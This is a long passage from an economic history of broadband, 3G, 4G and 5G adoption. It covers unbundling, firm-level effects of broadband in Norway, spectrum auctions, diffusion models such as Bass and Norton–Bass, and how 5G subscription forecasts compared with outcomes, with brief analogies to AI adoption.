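The evidence on investment is less favorable to unbundling. *Whence Competition in Network Industries*, which compares rich countries over time, found that unbundling rules did not promote broadband investment. However, penetration and speeds were higher where competitors could connect their own equipment directly to the incumbent's network, and lower where rules made this harder. Entrants also seem to have climbed only part of the ladder of investment. In 27 European countries between 2002 and 2009, some moved up from resale to renting bare copper, but there was little sign that renting led them to build their own networks.

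Both sides of the debate over unbundling have cited Korea as evidence. *Building broadband* credits unbundling with letting new DSL providers link their apartment-block equipment to KT's network. But Kelly and colleagues, who did their research in May 2002, reported that Korea had not implemented unbundling. In their account, Hanaro built its own broadband network partly because it had no easy way to win KT's telephone customers. If Korea had not unbundled by May 2002, unbundling can't explain most of the growth in broadband, since over 40% of households already had it by then.

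Sharing rules probably brought adoption forward by a few years in dense areas where the incumbent had no strong competitor, but they did not solve the problem of homes that no company wanted to reach.

### What a connection did for firms

Comparing firms with and without broadband is a poor test of its effects, because successful firms may buy it first. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used Norway's rollout as a better test. The government wanted broadband everywhere at a uniform price but had limited funds, so the network reached different municipalities at different times. The order depended partly on mountains, fjords and the routes of existing roads and tunnels. In 2000, even Oslo had coverage for less than a third of its households.

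The researchers measured broadband coverage in each of Norway's 428 municipalities from 2001 to 2007 and linked it to records of workers' pay and firms' accounts. They asked whether wages, employment and output changed more in places where coverage had grown more. Their method controls for permanent differences between municipalities, such as higher wages in Oslo, and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

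The design is valid only if the rollout did not follow local economic trends, and there is good evidence that it didn't. The order of the rollout was unrelated to earlier growth in wages and employment or to the mix of local industries. Towns did get broadband sooner until 2002, but the results held when the researchers left out the three biggest cities or allowed for a separate trend in each municipality.

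Broadband helped graduates and slightly hurt the least educated. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage.

| | Hourly wages | Share of people in work |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| High-school graduates | −0.8%* | +0.4 points* |
| No high-school diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Firms gained more than their workers did. Full broadband coverage raised output by about 4% for the same labour and capital, but only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their pay, at least in the short run. Some workers gained and others lost, probably because of the kind of work they did. Broadband raised wages in jobs that involved solving problems and handling information, and lowered them in jobs made up of routine tasks.

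A connection did little for some of the firms in these averages. When coverage in a municipality rose by ten percentage points, only about 2.3% more of its firms took up broadband. The firms that took it up in response were larger and had more graduates and computers than others in their industry. Greater coverage also did not make firms more likely to take orders online, one of the advanced uses that had been rare among American businesses in 2000.

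The published estimates also allow a rough calculation of which firms gained. For a firm with typical capital and a typical wage bill for workers without degrees, predicted output rises with coverage only if the firm spends more than about $41,000 a year on graduates (in 1998 prices), roughly the pay of one full-time graduate. The threshold is imprecise, and the study left out firms with no graduates, but it suggests that many small firms had too few graduates to benefit. Akerman and colleagues could not observe how firms reorganised their work around broadband, which also matters for AI.

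American studies found a similar pattern. Akerman and colleagues cite later work by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, who linked internet investment to growth in wages and employment in some US counties but not others. They also cite Atasoy, who found a stronger link in counties with more college graduates.

Estimates for whole countries are much larger. *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck, Kretschmer and Woessmann, 2011) estimated that ten extra points of broadband penetration raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points across rich countries. In Norway, ten extra points of coverage raised firms' output by a one-time 0.4%. That coverage led only 2.3% of firms to sign up, so ten points of adoption would give a one-time gain of about 1.7%. Under the national estimate, income would rise by that much within two years and then keep gaining.

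Some of the gap could be real, since firms may benefit when their customers and suppliers get connected. But countries that adopted broadband quickly also differed in many other ways, and the effects of all those differences are hard to rule out with only a few dozen countries. The Norwegian estimate is the more reliable guide to the effect of a connection within a few years.

### Availability, price and interest

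Around 2000, lack of availability was the main limit on broadband adoption in most places. How long this lasted depended on the country and on the speed that counted as broadband. Most Norwegian municipalities had fairly high coverage by 2005, but at a threshold of 256 kilobits a second. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first set its threshold at 200 kilobits a second and by 2015 required 25 megabits, over a hundred times as fast. By the 2015 standard, 17% of all Americans and 53% of rural Americans still had no fixed broadband available where they lived.

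By then, availability explained only a small part of why some Americans had no home broadband. *Home Broadband 2015* (Horrigan and Duggan, 2015), a Pew report that didn't set such a high speed threshold, found that 55% of rural adults, 67% of urban adults and 70% of suburban adults had broadband at home. So a third of urban adults went without it, although it was available to nearly all of them. The income gap was about four times as wide as the urban-rural gap. Among adults with household incomes over $100,000 a year, 90% had broadband, compared with 41% of those with household incomes under $20,000.

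Price and lack of interest are harder to separate. A third of the people without home broadband gave the monthly cost as their main reason, and another 10% gave the cost of a computer. Yet 70% said they were not interested in subscribing in future, some of them presumably because of the price. Horrigan and Duggan looked separately at the 46% of non-subscribers who had never had broadband and did not want it. In this group, 25% gave monthly cost as the main obstacle, compared with 40% of the other non-subscribers. A subsidy would have been more likely to persuade those others to subscribe.

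More than a third of non-subscribers, or about 12% of all adults, had once had home broadband and no longer did. The standard adoption formulas don't account for people who give up a technology. When people do, adoption can level off well before everyone who wants the technology has it, and it can rise again if prices or needs change. Pew recorded 70% of adults with home broadband in 2013, 77% in 2021 and 79% in 2024, so a forecaster who took the 2013 figure as the ceiling would have set it too low. Changes in Pew's questions and survey methods do make the later figures less comparable.

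Some adults were also using smartphones instead of home broadband. The share of adults with a smartphone but no home broadband rose from 8% in 2013 to 13% in 2015, and from 13% to 21% among those with household incomes below $20,000. Many smartphone-only adults told Pew that the phone did everything they needed online.

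## 3G, smartphones and 4G, 1999 to 2018

By 2015, some Americans were using phones in place of home broadband, and those phones ran on 3G and 4G, the third and fourth generations of mobile network. Each generation is a set of technical standards, and moving to a new one takes new transmitters and new phones. 2G made calls digital in the early 1990s and added text messages. Engineers designed 3G to carry data fast enough for web pages and video. In 2000, European operators paid huge sums for the right to run it, but for several years few customers wanted it. 4G launched at the end of 2009 and spread much faster, largely because people by then owned phones that could use it.

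### The licence auctions

A mobile network needs radio spectrum, a range of frequencies that governments license to stop users interfering with one another. The UK government auctioned five 3G licences from 6 March to 27 April 2000. Thirteen companies bid over 150 rounds, and the winners paid £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of gross national product, according to *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2001) by Binmore and Klemperer, who led the team of economists advising on the auction's design.

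Almost nobody expected that price. *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that in January 2000 the government's advisers predicted £1 billion to £3 billion. The highest outside estimate it found was £6 billion, which the investment bank Lehman Brothers published after bidding had begun. Most of the bidders who answered its survey had also expected to pay less.

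The companies kept bidding partly because the number of mobile subscribers in the UK had grown from 1 million in 1992 to 10 million in 1998 and 35 million in 2000. The four existing operators also feared losing those customers to a rival with 3G, so a licence was worth more to them than the new income it might bring. Record telecom share prices made money easy to raise. Because the bidding was open, each company could also see others offering similar sums and take that as a sign that the price was sensible. This was weak evidence, since none of them had ever sold a 3G service. That November, after share prices had fallen, the same agency offered 42 regional licences for fixed wireless broadband and failed to sell 26.

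Seven companies bid for six licences in Germany's 3G auction in August 2000. The winners paid about €51 billion, more than in the UK but less per resident.

Critics blamed the licence fees for the slow rollout that followed. Binmore and Klemperer, who were not neutral because they had designed the auction, replied that a fee paid once, in advance, should not affect later prices, because a company will charge the most profitable price whatever its licence cost. They accepted that a shortage of finance could in theory hold back investment but doubted that many highly profitable projects would go unfunded. Bidders told the National Audit Office that the fees had made borrowing significantly harder, but the office found no strong evidence that this would reduce the economic benefits of 3G.

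High licence fees can't explain Finland's delay in launching 3G. The country gave its licences away in March 1999, but its operators did not launch commercial services until late 2004, more than a year after the first British launch.

### Networks without suitable phones

People in Japan were already using the internet on their phones. In February 1999 the country's largest mobile operator, NTT DoCoMo, launched i-mode, which offered e-mail and simple websites over a 2G network and added charges to the customer's phone bill. About two years later, i-mode had more than 20 million subscribers. When DoCoMo began a 3G trial in May 2001, 147,000 people applied for about 4,500 places.

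The full service opened that October and started badly. By September 2002, only 0.01% of the world's mobile subscribers, or about 110,000 people, used the same 3G standard as DoCoMo, according to industry data reproduced by UMTS World, a website about 3G. Early phones' batteries ran down quickly, and the phones did not work on DoCoMo's older network, so customers lost service wherever 3G coverage stopped.

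European operators launched 3G later than they had expected. In a survey cited in the ITU's *GSM Case Study*, 65% of operators thought that consumers in their country would have commercial 3G by 2002. Jha and Saha date the launches to 2003 in the UK and Italy and 2004 in Germany and France.

In 2001 the National Audit Office had identified phones as the likely main limit on 3G. A 3G phone needed more software, more power and a larger screen, and it had to switch to 2G outside the cities. Early estimates put its price at about £500. Manufacturers were reluctant to mass-produce these phones before they knew customers would buy them, and customers had little reason to buy the few on sale. By 2004 operators were complaining about the phones' size, appearance and battery life, while equipment makers replied that the networks weren't ready for proper testing (Mobile Europe, 2004).

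Customers who bought a 3G phone had few uses for 3G. Video calling, the most heavily promoted feature, worked only with the few other people who had the right phone. In *Analyst Angle*, a 2018 review of past network launches, Mallinson recalls that many people in 2004 preferred slim 2G phones such as Motorola's RAZR. Hutchison, the new entrant in the UK, ended up selling 3G as a source of cheap voice calls and subsidising the phones heavily. An upgrade to 2G called EDGE then came close to matching 3G's original top speed of 384 kilobits a second. Even unlimited data plans did little to raise demand, which suggests that price was not yet the limiting factor.

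However, 3G could spread without the modern smartphone. More than half of DoCoMo's customers had moved to 3G by the end of 2006, before Apple released the iPhone. DoCoMo specified its own phones and already ran popular data services, so it could fix problems with the phones and move those services to 3G. Most European operators had neither advantage.

### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2002 the research company Forrester published forecasts based on interviews with executives at 26 holders of European 3G licences. According to Forrester's *Europe's 3G Operators Won't See Break-Even Until 2014 At The Earliest*, the operators expected about half of European mobile users to be on 3G in 2007. Forrester itself expected about 10%, citing technical setbacks, late phones, slow negotiations over new services and cautious consumers.

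The European Commission's *Progress Report on the Single European Electronic Communications Market 2007* (2008) put the share at 20% at the end of that year, or just over 88 million subscriptions. The true figure may be lower, because 88 million is 16% of the 553 million mobile subscriptions in the same report. Forrester was largely right about the obstacles but too pessimistic by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The operators were further off, too optimistic by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

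Forecasts over a year or two did better. In 2004 another research company, Analysys, predicted 5.3 million 3G subscribers in Western Europe at the end of that year and 27 million at the end of 2005. Mobile Europe's *UMTS Forum claims 16 million 3G subscribers globally* reports an industry count for the end of 2004, with about a third of the subscribers, or about 5.3 million, in Europe. A year later Analysys counted 22.4 million in six countries, including the five largest, so its forecast of 27 million for the whole region was probably close.

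Analysys also predicted in 2004 that 240 million Western Europeans, or 70% of mobile subscribers, would have a 3G device by the end of 2009. By the end of 2007, the share across the EU was about 20%. Analysts could see the next year's launches and phone orders, but a five-year forecast required them to guess when people would find a use for 3G.

Even a forecast that seemed cautious at the time was generous. In March 2001 a German market researcher predicted that half of Germany's mobile users would be on 3G by 2010, and Internet News' *UMTS* (2001) presented this as slower than many people expected.

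### Smartphones and application stores

Laptops were the first large source of 3G data traffic outside Japan and Korea. From about 2006, operators sold cards and plug-in sticks that connected a computer to a faster version of 3G. Laptops already had good screens, keyboards and plenty of software, so they needed only a connection.

The iPhone brought much of that to a phone in June 2007. It had a large touchscreen and a browser that could show ordinary web pages. The first model did not support 3G and ran only the applications Apple supplied. Apple added both 3G and an application store in July 2008. The store opened with about 500 applications, or apps, and users had downloaded a billion copies within nine months. Google opened a store for phones running its Android software that October.

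App stores removed the need to negotiate partnerships and revenue sharing, which Forrester had listed as an obstacle in 2002. Before them, a developer had usually needed a deal with each operator and separate versions of the software for many phone models. The stores offered standard terms, handled payment and reached customers in many countries. New apps gave people more reason to buy smartphones, and the growing number of owners gave developers more reason to write apps. The same dependence had slowed the spread of 3G phones, as manufacturers and customers waited for each other.

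AT&T, then the only US operator selling the iPhone, reported that its mobile data traffic grew roughly 50-fold in the three years to the end of 2009. Mallinson describes 3G congestion in New York and San Francisco that year as awful.

Pew Research Center in the United States and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tracked ownership among adults:

| Adults with a smartphone | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
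|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Pew) | 35% | 46% | 56% | 68% | 77% | 77% |
| United Kingdom (Ofcom) | 27% | 39% | 51% | 66% | 71% | 78% |

Pew's series starts too late to show when US smartphone ownership passed 10%, but industry surveys of mobile subscribers suggest it was around 2008. Ownership therefore took four to five years to rise from 10% to 50%, only slightly less time than home internet access or broadband. Reaching 10% took about a year counting from the first iPhone, but about six years counting from 2002, when BlackBerry and Palm were already selling phones with e-mail and a web browser.

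### Why 4G spread faster

The first 4G networks, using a standard called LTE, opened in Oslo and Stockholm in December 2009. Smartphone owners were already overloading 3G, so the operators did not have to create demand for mobile data. Mallinson adds that LTE phones soon matched 3G phones in size and battery life. A smartphone already had an expensive screen and processor, so adding a 4G radio raised its price by a smaller percentage than adding a 3G radio had raised the price of a basic phone. In the United States, operators also ran LTE on large blocks of new low-frequency spectrum. Low-frequency signals travel further and pass through walls more easily, so coverage was good from the start.

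The curves that Jha and Saha fitted to UK subscriptions give approximate dates for 3G and 4G. The 3G and 4G percentages below are subscriptions as a share of the whole population.

| | Launch | Reached 10% | Reached 50% | Launch to 10% | 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US smartphones (adults) | 2002 or 2007 | About 2008 | Late 2012 | 1 to 6 years | 4 to 5 years |
| UK 3G | March 2003 | Around the end of 2006 | Early 2010 | 3½ to 4 years | About 3 years |
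| UK 4G | October 2012 | First half of 2014 | Second half of 2015 | About 1½ years | About 1½ years |

Subscription counts overstate the number of mobile users. Forrester's *European Mobile Ownership Will Reach Saturation Point* estimated that Europe had 1.15 subscriptions per user in 2002, partly because operators counted inactive prepaid phones. An adjustment of that size would shift the dates by some months but leave 4G well ahead.

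The UK figures also make 4G's spread look faster because it launched there almost three years after it did in Oslo and Stockholm, so British customers could choose from phones that manufacturers had already improved and sold elsewhere. Across the four countries in the study, 4G subscriptions in September 2016 ranged from about 29 per 100 people in Italy to 68 in the UK, although 4G launched in both countries in 2012.

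How quickly a country adopts one mobile generation is a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt the next. The 2020 blog post *Which Demand Curve for 5G?* reproduces data showing that Americans were among the slower adopters of 2G and 3G but among the fastest adopters of 4G. This is evidence against explaining adoption speed by a nation's general enthusiasm for technology.

### The Norton–Bass model

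Most new 4G users were giving up 3G or 2G, which the basic Bass model can't represent. John Norton and Frank Bass published an extension for successive generations in 1987 and tested it on sales of computer memory chips. In their model each generation has its own Bass curve, and also takes users from the one before. With two generations, the numbers of users are:

S₁(t) = m₁F₁(t) × [1 − F₂(t − τ)]

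S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ) × [m₂ + m₁F₁(t)]

Here m₁ is the number of people who would eventually use the first generation if nothing replaced it, and m₂ is the number of extra people only the second attracts. The second generation launches τ years after the first. F₁ and F₂ are ordinary Bass curves, rising from 0 at launch towards 1. The first equation takes the users the first generation would have had and subtracts the fraction who have switched to the second. The second equation adds those people to the second generation's own new users.

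Suppose m₁ is 40 million, m₂ is 20 million and the second generation launches after ten years. Both generations have the coefficients used earlier, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4. Figures in the table are in millions.

| Years since first launch | First-generation users | Second-generation users | Of these, taken from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 31.6 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
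| 25 | 3.2 | 55.1 | 36.7 |

The first generation peaks at about 32 million users in year 14, although 40 million would eventually have used it. Someone who fitted a single curve to its user numbers would probably take 32 million as the ceiling and conclude that demand was exhausted. But the total number of users across both generations is still rising in year 14 and will approach 60 million.

Norton and Bass's assumption that p and q stay the same from one generation to the next works badly for mobile networks. In Jha and Saha's estimates, q was about twice as high for 4G as for 3G in the UK and nearly three times as high in France. A forecaster who carried the 3G coefficients forward would have predicted that 4G would spread far more slowly than it did, even with a model that handled switching between generations correctly.

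The original model also groups people who switch from the first generation with those who skip it. Jiang and Jain published a version in 2012 that separates them. The distinction matters because only people who switch have to give up a service that already works. Jha and Saha concluded that Germans and Italians were more likely than the British or French to go straight from 2G to 4G. But they fitted a separate curve to each generation's total subscriptions, and those totals don't show which network a new 4G customer had left.

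### Fitted curves in four countries

Jha and Saha's comparison of the Bass, Gompertz and logistic curves also shows how a close fit can mislead. The three models often fit almost equally well. For 2G in the UK, their typical errors were within about 3% of each other. The 2G data also began only in 2003, roughly a decade after launch, so they show little about how 2G took off.

Some of the fitted ceilings exceeded the world's population. The Bass model implied that Italy would eventually have 9.7 billion 2G subscribers and Germany 15.5 billion 3G subscribers, even though both curves followed the existing data fairly closely.

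The researchers also tested the models as forecasting tools by holding back the last 4 to 15 quarters of data and comparing them with each model's predictions. They published these average errors for France only:

| | Bass | Gompertz | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | 44–50% | 17–19% | 22–23% |
| 3G | 5–7% | 5–6% | 5–8% |
| 4G | 3% | 30–34% | 3–4% |

The Bass model fitted French 2G subscriptions far more closely than the other models but forecast them worst. For 4G, the Gompertz curve fitted slightly better than the others but missed the held-back data by about a third.

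Even the small errors may understate how inaccurate the forecasts were. The 4G errors barely change whether the researchers held back 4 quarters or 15, although the French series had only 25. A forecast from ten quarters of data, several of them before the commercial launch, should be much less accurate than one from 21. The researchers may therefore have fitted the coefficients using data they were supposed to hold back.

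Later 4G counts are a stricter test of the forecasts. The Bass model's fitted ceiling for France was 33.9 million 4G subscribers, only 18% above the 28.7 million at the end of the data. The ceilings for Germany, Italy and the UK were between 7% and 17% above their latest figures. This is the low-ceiling error that Van den Bulte and Lilien warned about. For their final forecasts, Jha and Saha raised those three ceilings to roughly the size of each country's population but left the French one at 33.9 million. France's telecom regulator counted more than 40 million active 4G SIM cards by the end of 2017.

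Other studies of mobile adoption also disagree about the best curve. *The Pattern and Determinants of Diffusion of 3G Telephony in Europe* (Qi, 2012) found that the Gompertz curve fitted European 3G best between 2003 and 2012. The thesis also describes a study of India in which the Gompertz curve fitted best but implied a ceiling of 333 mobile subscriptions per 100 people. In research on Taiwan, the Gompertz curve did best before adoption took off and the logistic curve did best later. This is little help to forecasters, who have to choose a curve before they know how the rest of the rollout will go.

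### Phone replacement as a clock

Most people get a new generation of network when they replace their phone. This sets a limit on the speed of adoption that a forecaster can estimate without fitting an S-curve. If owners replace a fraction r of all phones each year, and a share s of new phones supports the new generation, then

share this year = (1 − r) × share last year + r × s

Suppose s is 20% in the first year, 50% in the second, 80% in the third and 100% in the fourth. If phones last two years on average, r is about 0.5, and 55% of owners have a compatible phone after three years. If phones last four years, r is 0.25, and the share is 32% after three years and 49% after four.

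Adoption depends as much on the share of new phones that support the new network as on how often people replace their phones. If phones still last two years, but only 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of new ones support the network in successive years, just 13% of owners have a compatible phone after four years. This is similar to 3G in Europe, which reached 11% at the end of 2006. People were replacing their phones regularly, but mostly with 2G models.

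Manufacturers soon put 4G radios into the smartphones that people were going to buy anyway. Mallinson reports that smartphones made up more than half of worldwide phone sales by 2013, and that more than half of the modem chips shipped by the end of 2015 included LTE. Operators encouraged frequent replacement by subsidising phones for customers who signed two-year contracts. The research company Kantar estimated that Americans kept a smartphone for an average of 20.5 months in 2013, rising to 22.7 months in 2016 as those subsidies disappeared.

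The calculation works only for people who already have a phone, and it measures access rather than use. Some owners never pay for data, and others live where the new network doesn't reach. Forrester's *3G Will Become The Dominant Technology For Mobile Phones*, which covers 2005 to 2010, forecast that people would acquire 3G phones faster than they took up mobile internet services. It reported that 21% of European subscribers used such services at least once a month, and predicted that no more than half would use them regularly by the end of 2010. Its reasons were that few people wanted to pay and that the internet worked better on a computer.

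### Coverage without use

Mobile networks reached many places that broadband cables had not, but coverage still depended on population density. The UK's 3G licences required operators to cover only 80% of the population by 2007, compared with 90% for earlier generations, because 3G needed more transmitters. In 2004 European 3G was still mostly limited to big towns and cities.

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, divides the people who don't use mobile internet into two groups. Its "coverage gap" is the share of the world's population living outside the reach of a mobile broadband network, meaning 3G or better. Its "usage gap" is the share who live within reach of one but do not use mobile internet. At the end of 2018 the population divided as follows:

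| | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Using mobile internet | 3.5 billion | 47% |
| Covered but not using it | 3.3 billion | 43% |
| Not covered | 750 million | 10% |

More than four in five of the people who weren't using mobile internet already lived where they could get a signal. Operators had extended coverage quickly, since about a quarter of the world's population had been out of range in 2014. By the end of 2024 only 4% were out of range, but another 38% had coverage and still didn't use mobile internet.

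Children account for part of the usage gap, because the GSMA counts the whole population and about a quarter of the world's people were under 15 in 2018. Among adults in poorer countries, its surveys found that the main barriers were the cost of phones and data and a lack of reading or digital skills. Cheaper phones help with the first barrier but do little for people who can't read what is on the screen.

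## 5G, 2016 to 2026

Equipment makers and mobile operators said 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, would give phones faster connections, as 4G had, and give factories, ports and vehicles connections reliable enough to run machinery. Several analysts explicitly based their forecasts on the adoption curves of 3G and 4G. 5G therefore shows how well reference class forecasting works when the past cases are about as similar to the new one as a forecaster could hope for.

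### How long adoption took

South Korea's three operators launched 5G for phones in April 2019, closely followed by Verizon in the United States. China's operators launched on a large scale that November. By the end of 2019, 50 operators in 27 countries had launched 5G, according to Analysys Mason's *5G will account for 22% of mobile subscribers worldwide in 2024* (2020).

| Date | 5G subscriptions worldwide |
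|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 13 million |
| End of 2020 | 220 to 250 million |
| End of 2021 | About 550 million |
| End of 2022 | About 930 million |
| End of 2023 | About 1.6 billion |
| End of 2024 | About 2.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | 2.96 billion |
| March 2026 | 3.1 billion |
| September 2026 | Over 3.4 billion |

Most of these figures come from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Ericsson (2019) estimated the total for 2019, and Ericsson (2023) put 5G subscriptions at about 1.6 billion at the end of 2023, almost one in five mobile subscriptions. Ericsson (2026) gives the March 2026 count and reports that about 660 million subscriptions were new in 2025, which implies the 2024 figure. The 2021 and 2025 figures come from Ericsson data in IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026), and the latest count is from Baburajan (2026), in *Ericsson Mobility Report*.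 The other figures come from two research companies. ABI Research counted 934 million subscribers in 2022. The 2020 range comes from CCS Insight estimates reported in Information Age's *Global 5G connections to reach 3.6 billion in 2025* and 5Gradar's *5G connections forecast to hit 3.6 billion worldwide by 2025*.

5G subscriptions reached 10% of the world's population in the second half of 2022, about three and a half years after launch. Ericsson expects about 4.2 billion at the end of 2027, or roughly 50%, so the second stage, from 10% to 50%, should take a little over five years. 4G in the UK took only about a year and a half for each stage, but the world figure includes countries that launched 5G years after South Korea. Worldwide, 5G spread faster than 4G. Ericsson (2021) estimated that it would reach a billion subscriptions two years sooner than 4G had. At the end of 2025, 5G made up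 79% of mobile subscriptions in North America and 54% in Western Europe, but 11% in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Forecasts and outcomes

One of the earliest forecasts, ABI Research's *5G in 2020 Will Be Rare; Over 100 Million Subscribers by 2025* (2014), predicted that 5G would need more than five years to reach 100 million subscribers, two years longer than 4G. The company explained its reasoning a month later in *Prediction is Very Difficult” and for 5G, Few Have the Bona Fides* (2015). It argued that an analyst could start from 3G or 4G uptake and then consider which countries would move first. It expected 100 million subscribers by 2025, about 1% of the world total, which would leave 5G on the "flat part of the Bass model S-curve".

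5G passed 100 million subscribers in 2020, less than two years after launch. ABI estimated that 4G had taken a little over three years, so repeating the 4G figure would have given a better forecast. ABI added two years because it expected 5G equipment to be complex and the network to consist of many small transmitters using very high frequencies. These details specific to 5G, which Kahneman and Tversky would call singular evidence, moved the forecast in the wrong direction. ABI's argument was reasonable for the network it expected, but operators mostly put 5G on existing masts and used lower frequencies.

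In a 2017 study, the GSMA and a Chinese government research institute made a similar mistake about China. The GSMA expected 5G to spread more slowly there than 4G, which Chinese operators had introduced after the equipment and phones had matured. According to ITPulse, the study forecast 1.1 billion 5G connections worldwide by 2025, including 428 million in China.

In October 2017, CCS Insight predicted that 5G would take a broadly similar path to 4G but start faster. It cited the Chinese government's ambitions, the rise of the equipment maker Huawei and how quickly Chinese customers had moved to 4G. It forecast 2.6 billion 5G connections in 2025.

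Ericsson's forecasts form a longer series. The company looks six years ahead and moves the final year forward each November (Ericsson, *Forecast methodology*). It predicted 150 million 5G subscriptions for 2021 (Satellite Markets, *Ericsson Mobility Report*, 2015) and 550 million for 2022 (Ericsson, *5G subscriptions to reach half a billion in 2022*, 2016). It then forecast a billion for 2023 (Ericsson, 2017) and 1.5 billion for 2024 (Ericsson, *5G estimated to reach 1.5 billion subscriptions in 2024*, 2018). Seven months later, it raised the 2024 forecast to 1.9 billion (Ericsson, 2019).

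The table compares these forecasts with the counts above. The last column estimates how early or late 5G reached each forecast level, assuming each forecast was for the end of the year.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, January 2015, for 2025 | 100 million | 2.96 billion | 30 | About 5 years early |
| Ericsson, November 2015, for 2021 | 150 million | 550 million | 3.7 | About a year early |
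| Ericsson, November 2016, for 2022 | 550 million | 930 million | 1.7 | A year early |
| GSMA study, 2017, for 2025 | 1.1 billion | 2.96 billion | 2.7 | Almost 3 years early |
| CCS Insight, October 2017, for 2025 | 2.6 billion | 2.96 billion | 1.1 | Half a year early |
| Ericsson, November 2017, for 2023 | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.6 | Almost a year early |
| Ericsson, November 2018, for 2024 | 1.5 billion | 2.3 billion | 1.5 | About a year early |
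| Ericsson, June 2019, for 2024 | 1.9 billion | 2.3 billion | 1.2 | Half a year early |
| Ericsson, November 2019, for 2025 | 2.6 billion | 2.96 billion | 1.1 | Half a year early |
| Analysys Mason, January 2020, for 2024 | 22% of subscribers | About 26% | 1.2 | Half a year early |
| CCS Insight, 2021, for 2025 | 3.6 billion | 2.96 billion | 0.8 | About a year late |
| Ericsson, June 2021, for 2026 | 3.5 billion | On course for 3.6 billion | 1.0 | On time |

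Ericsson's forecasts improved greatly when measured by the ratio, but much less when measured by timing. Its forecasts from 2015 to 2018 were about a year too slow, and those from 2019 were about half a year too slow. Early in an S-curve, user numbers can more than double in a year, so a modest timing error produces a large error in the number of users. Much of the one-year error was probably due to the starting date. In 2016 Ericsson expected standardised networks in 2020, but operators opened them in 2019.

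Ericsson's regional forecasts were also close. In November 2019 it forecast that 5G would make up 74% of subscriptions in North America, 56% in North East Asia and 55% in Europe by the end of 2025. The actual shares were 79% in North America, 60% in North East Asia and, for Western Europe alone, 54%.

More data did not always produce better forecasts. In 2018 CCS Insight raised its 5G forecast for 2025 to 2.7 billion, as Mobile World Live reported. Its *High Hopes for 5G Despite Near-Term Doubts* raised the figure to 2.8 billion in April 2019. The forecast had reached 3.2 billion by June 2020, according to *Outlook for 5G remains positive* (Alsop, 2020), and later rose to 3.6 billion. The April 2019 forecast was about 5% too low, although hardly anyone had 5G when CCS Insight made it. The 3.6 billion forecast was over 20% too high. By late 2020 more than half of new smartphones sold in China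 had 5G, and CCS Insight may have given too much weight to that exceptional start. ABI Research's 2022 forecast was too low. It predicted 3.1 billion subscribers for 2027, but Ericsson counted that many in March 2026.

Ericsson sells 5G equipment, so it had a reason to publish high forecasts, and most of the outcome figures are its own counts. But its subscription forecasts were too low, the opposite of the error a sales motive would produce.

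### Subscriptions without new habits

Ericsson counts a subscription as 5G when the customer has a device that supports 5G and connects to a network that offers it. In 2019 most operators with 5G charged about 20% more for it than for their nearest 4G plan, but once an operator includes 5G in ordinary plans, a customer who replaces a broken phone can become a 5G subscriber without noticing or doing anything new with it. AI adoption figures can similarly include people who didn't seek out AI when software companies add AI features to products that people already use.

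Analysys Mason expected people to be less eager for 5G than they had been for 4G. A typical 4G connection delivered about 20 megabits a second, and even very high-definition video needed only about 15. Most people already had smartphones and were keeping them longer. But Chinese manufacturers such as Xiaomi and Oppo were selling good mid-priced phones and would soon add 5G to them. Analysys Mason therefore expected people to replace their phones less often than in the 4G years, but more of the new phones to support the new network. Adoption slightly exceeded the forecast, which suggests that the supply of phones mattered more than enthusiasm for 5G.

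Data traffic grew less than expected, even with more subscribers. In 2019 Ericsson forecast that the average smartphone would use 24 gigabytes a month in 2025, enough for half an hour of high-definition video and six minutes of virtual reality a day. Actual use was 22 gigabytes. According to IEEE Techblog, Ericsson explained that some new devices and services, including augmented reality, had not reached the market or grown as expected. Annual traffic growth fell from just under 70% in late 2019 to just over 20% in late 2026.

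5G customers use more data than 4G customers, about twice as much in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines, according to Baburajan. But people who use a lot of data have more reason to buy a 5G phone, so the difference doesn't show that 5G doubled anyone's use.

Home broadband was an exception to the slow growth in new uses. An operator can connect a home through a mobile network instead of a cable, a service called fixed wireless access. Ericsson forecast 160 million such connections for 2025, over 4G and 5G combined, and there were 185 million. They were equal to about 2% of the number of mobile subscriptions but carried roughly 28% of mobile network traffic. CCS Insight had expected 5G fixed wireless to stay niche for many years. It was right that phones would far outnumber these connections, but their number was a poor guide to how much network capacity they would use.

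### Spectrum and masts

Much of 5G's extra speed depends on new spectrum. The low frequencies that helped 4G cover wide areas can carry little data, while very high frequencies can carry much more but only over short distances. Operators therefore wanted mid-band spectrum, which lies between the two.

Governments released 5G spectrum at different times. South Korea released it early, and by November 2019 over 6% of the country's mobile connections used 5G, more than in any other country. Analysys Mason reported that a lack of spectrum was holding back some Western European countries. The United States auctioned its most important block of mid-band spectrum in early 2021 for about $81 billion, but worries about interference with aircraft altimeters delayed its use until January 2022. India held its auction in August 2022, and its operators launched 5G that October. In 2026, 44% of subscriptions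 in India, Nepal and Bhutan are 5G. India's late start was therefore a poor guide to how fast customers would switch once the network opened.

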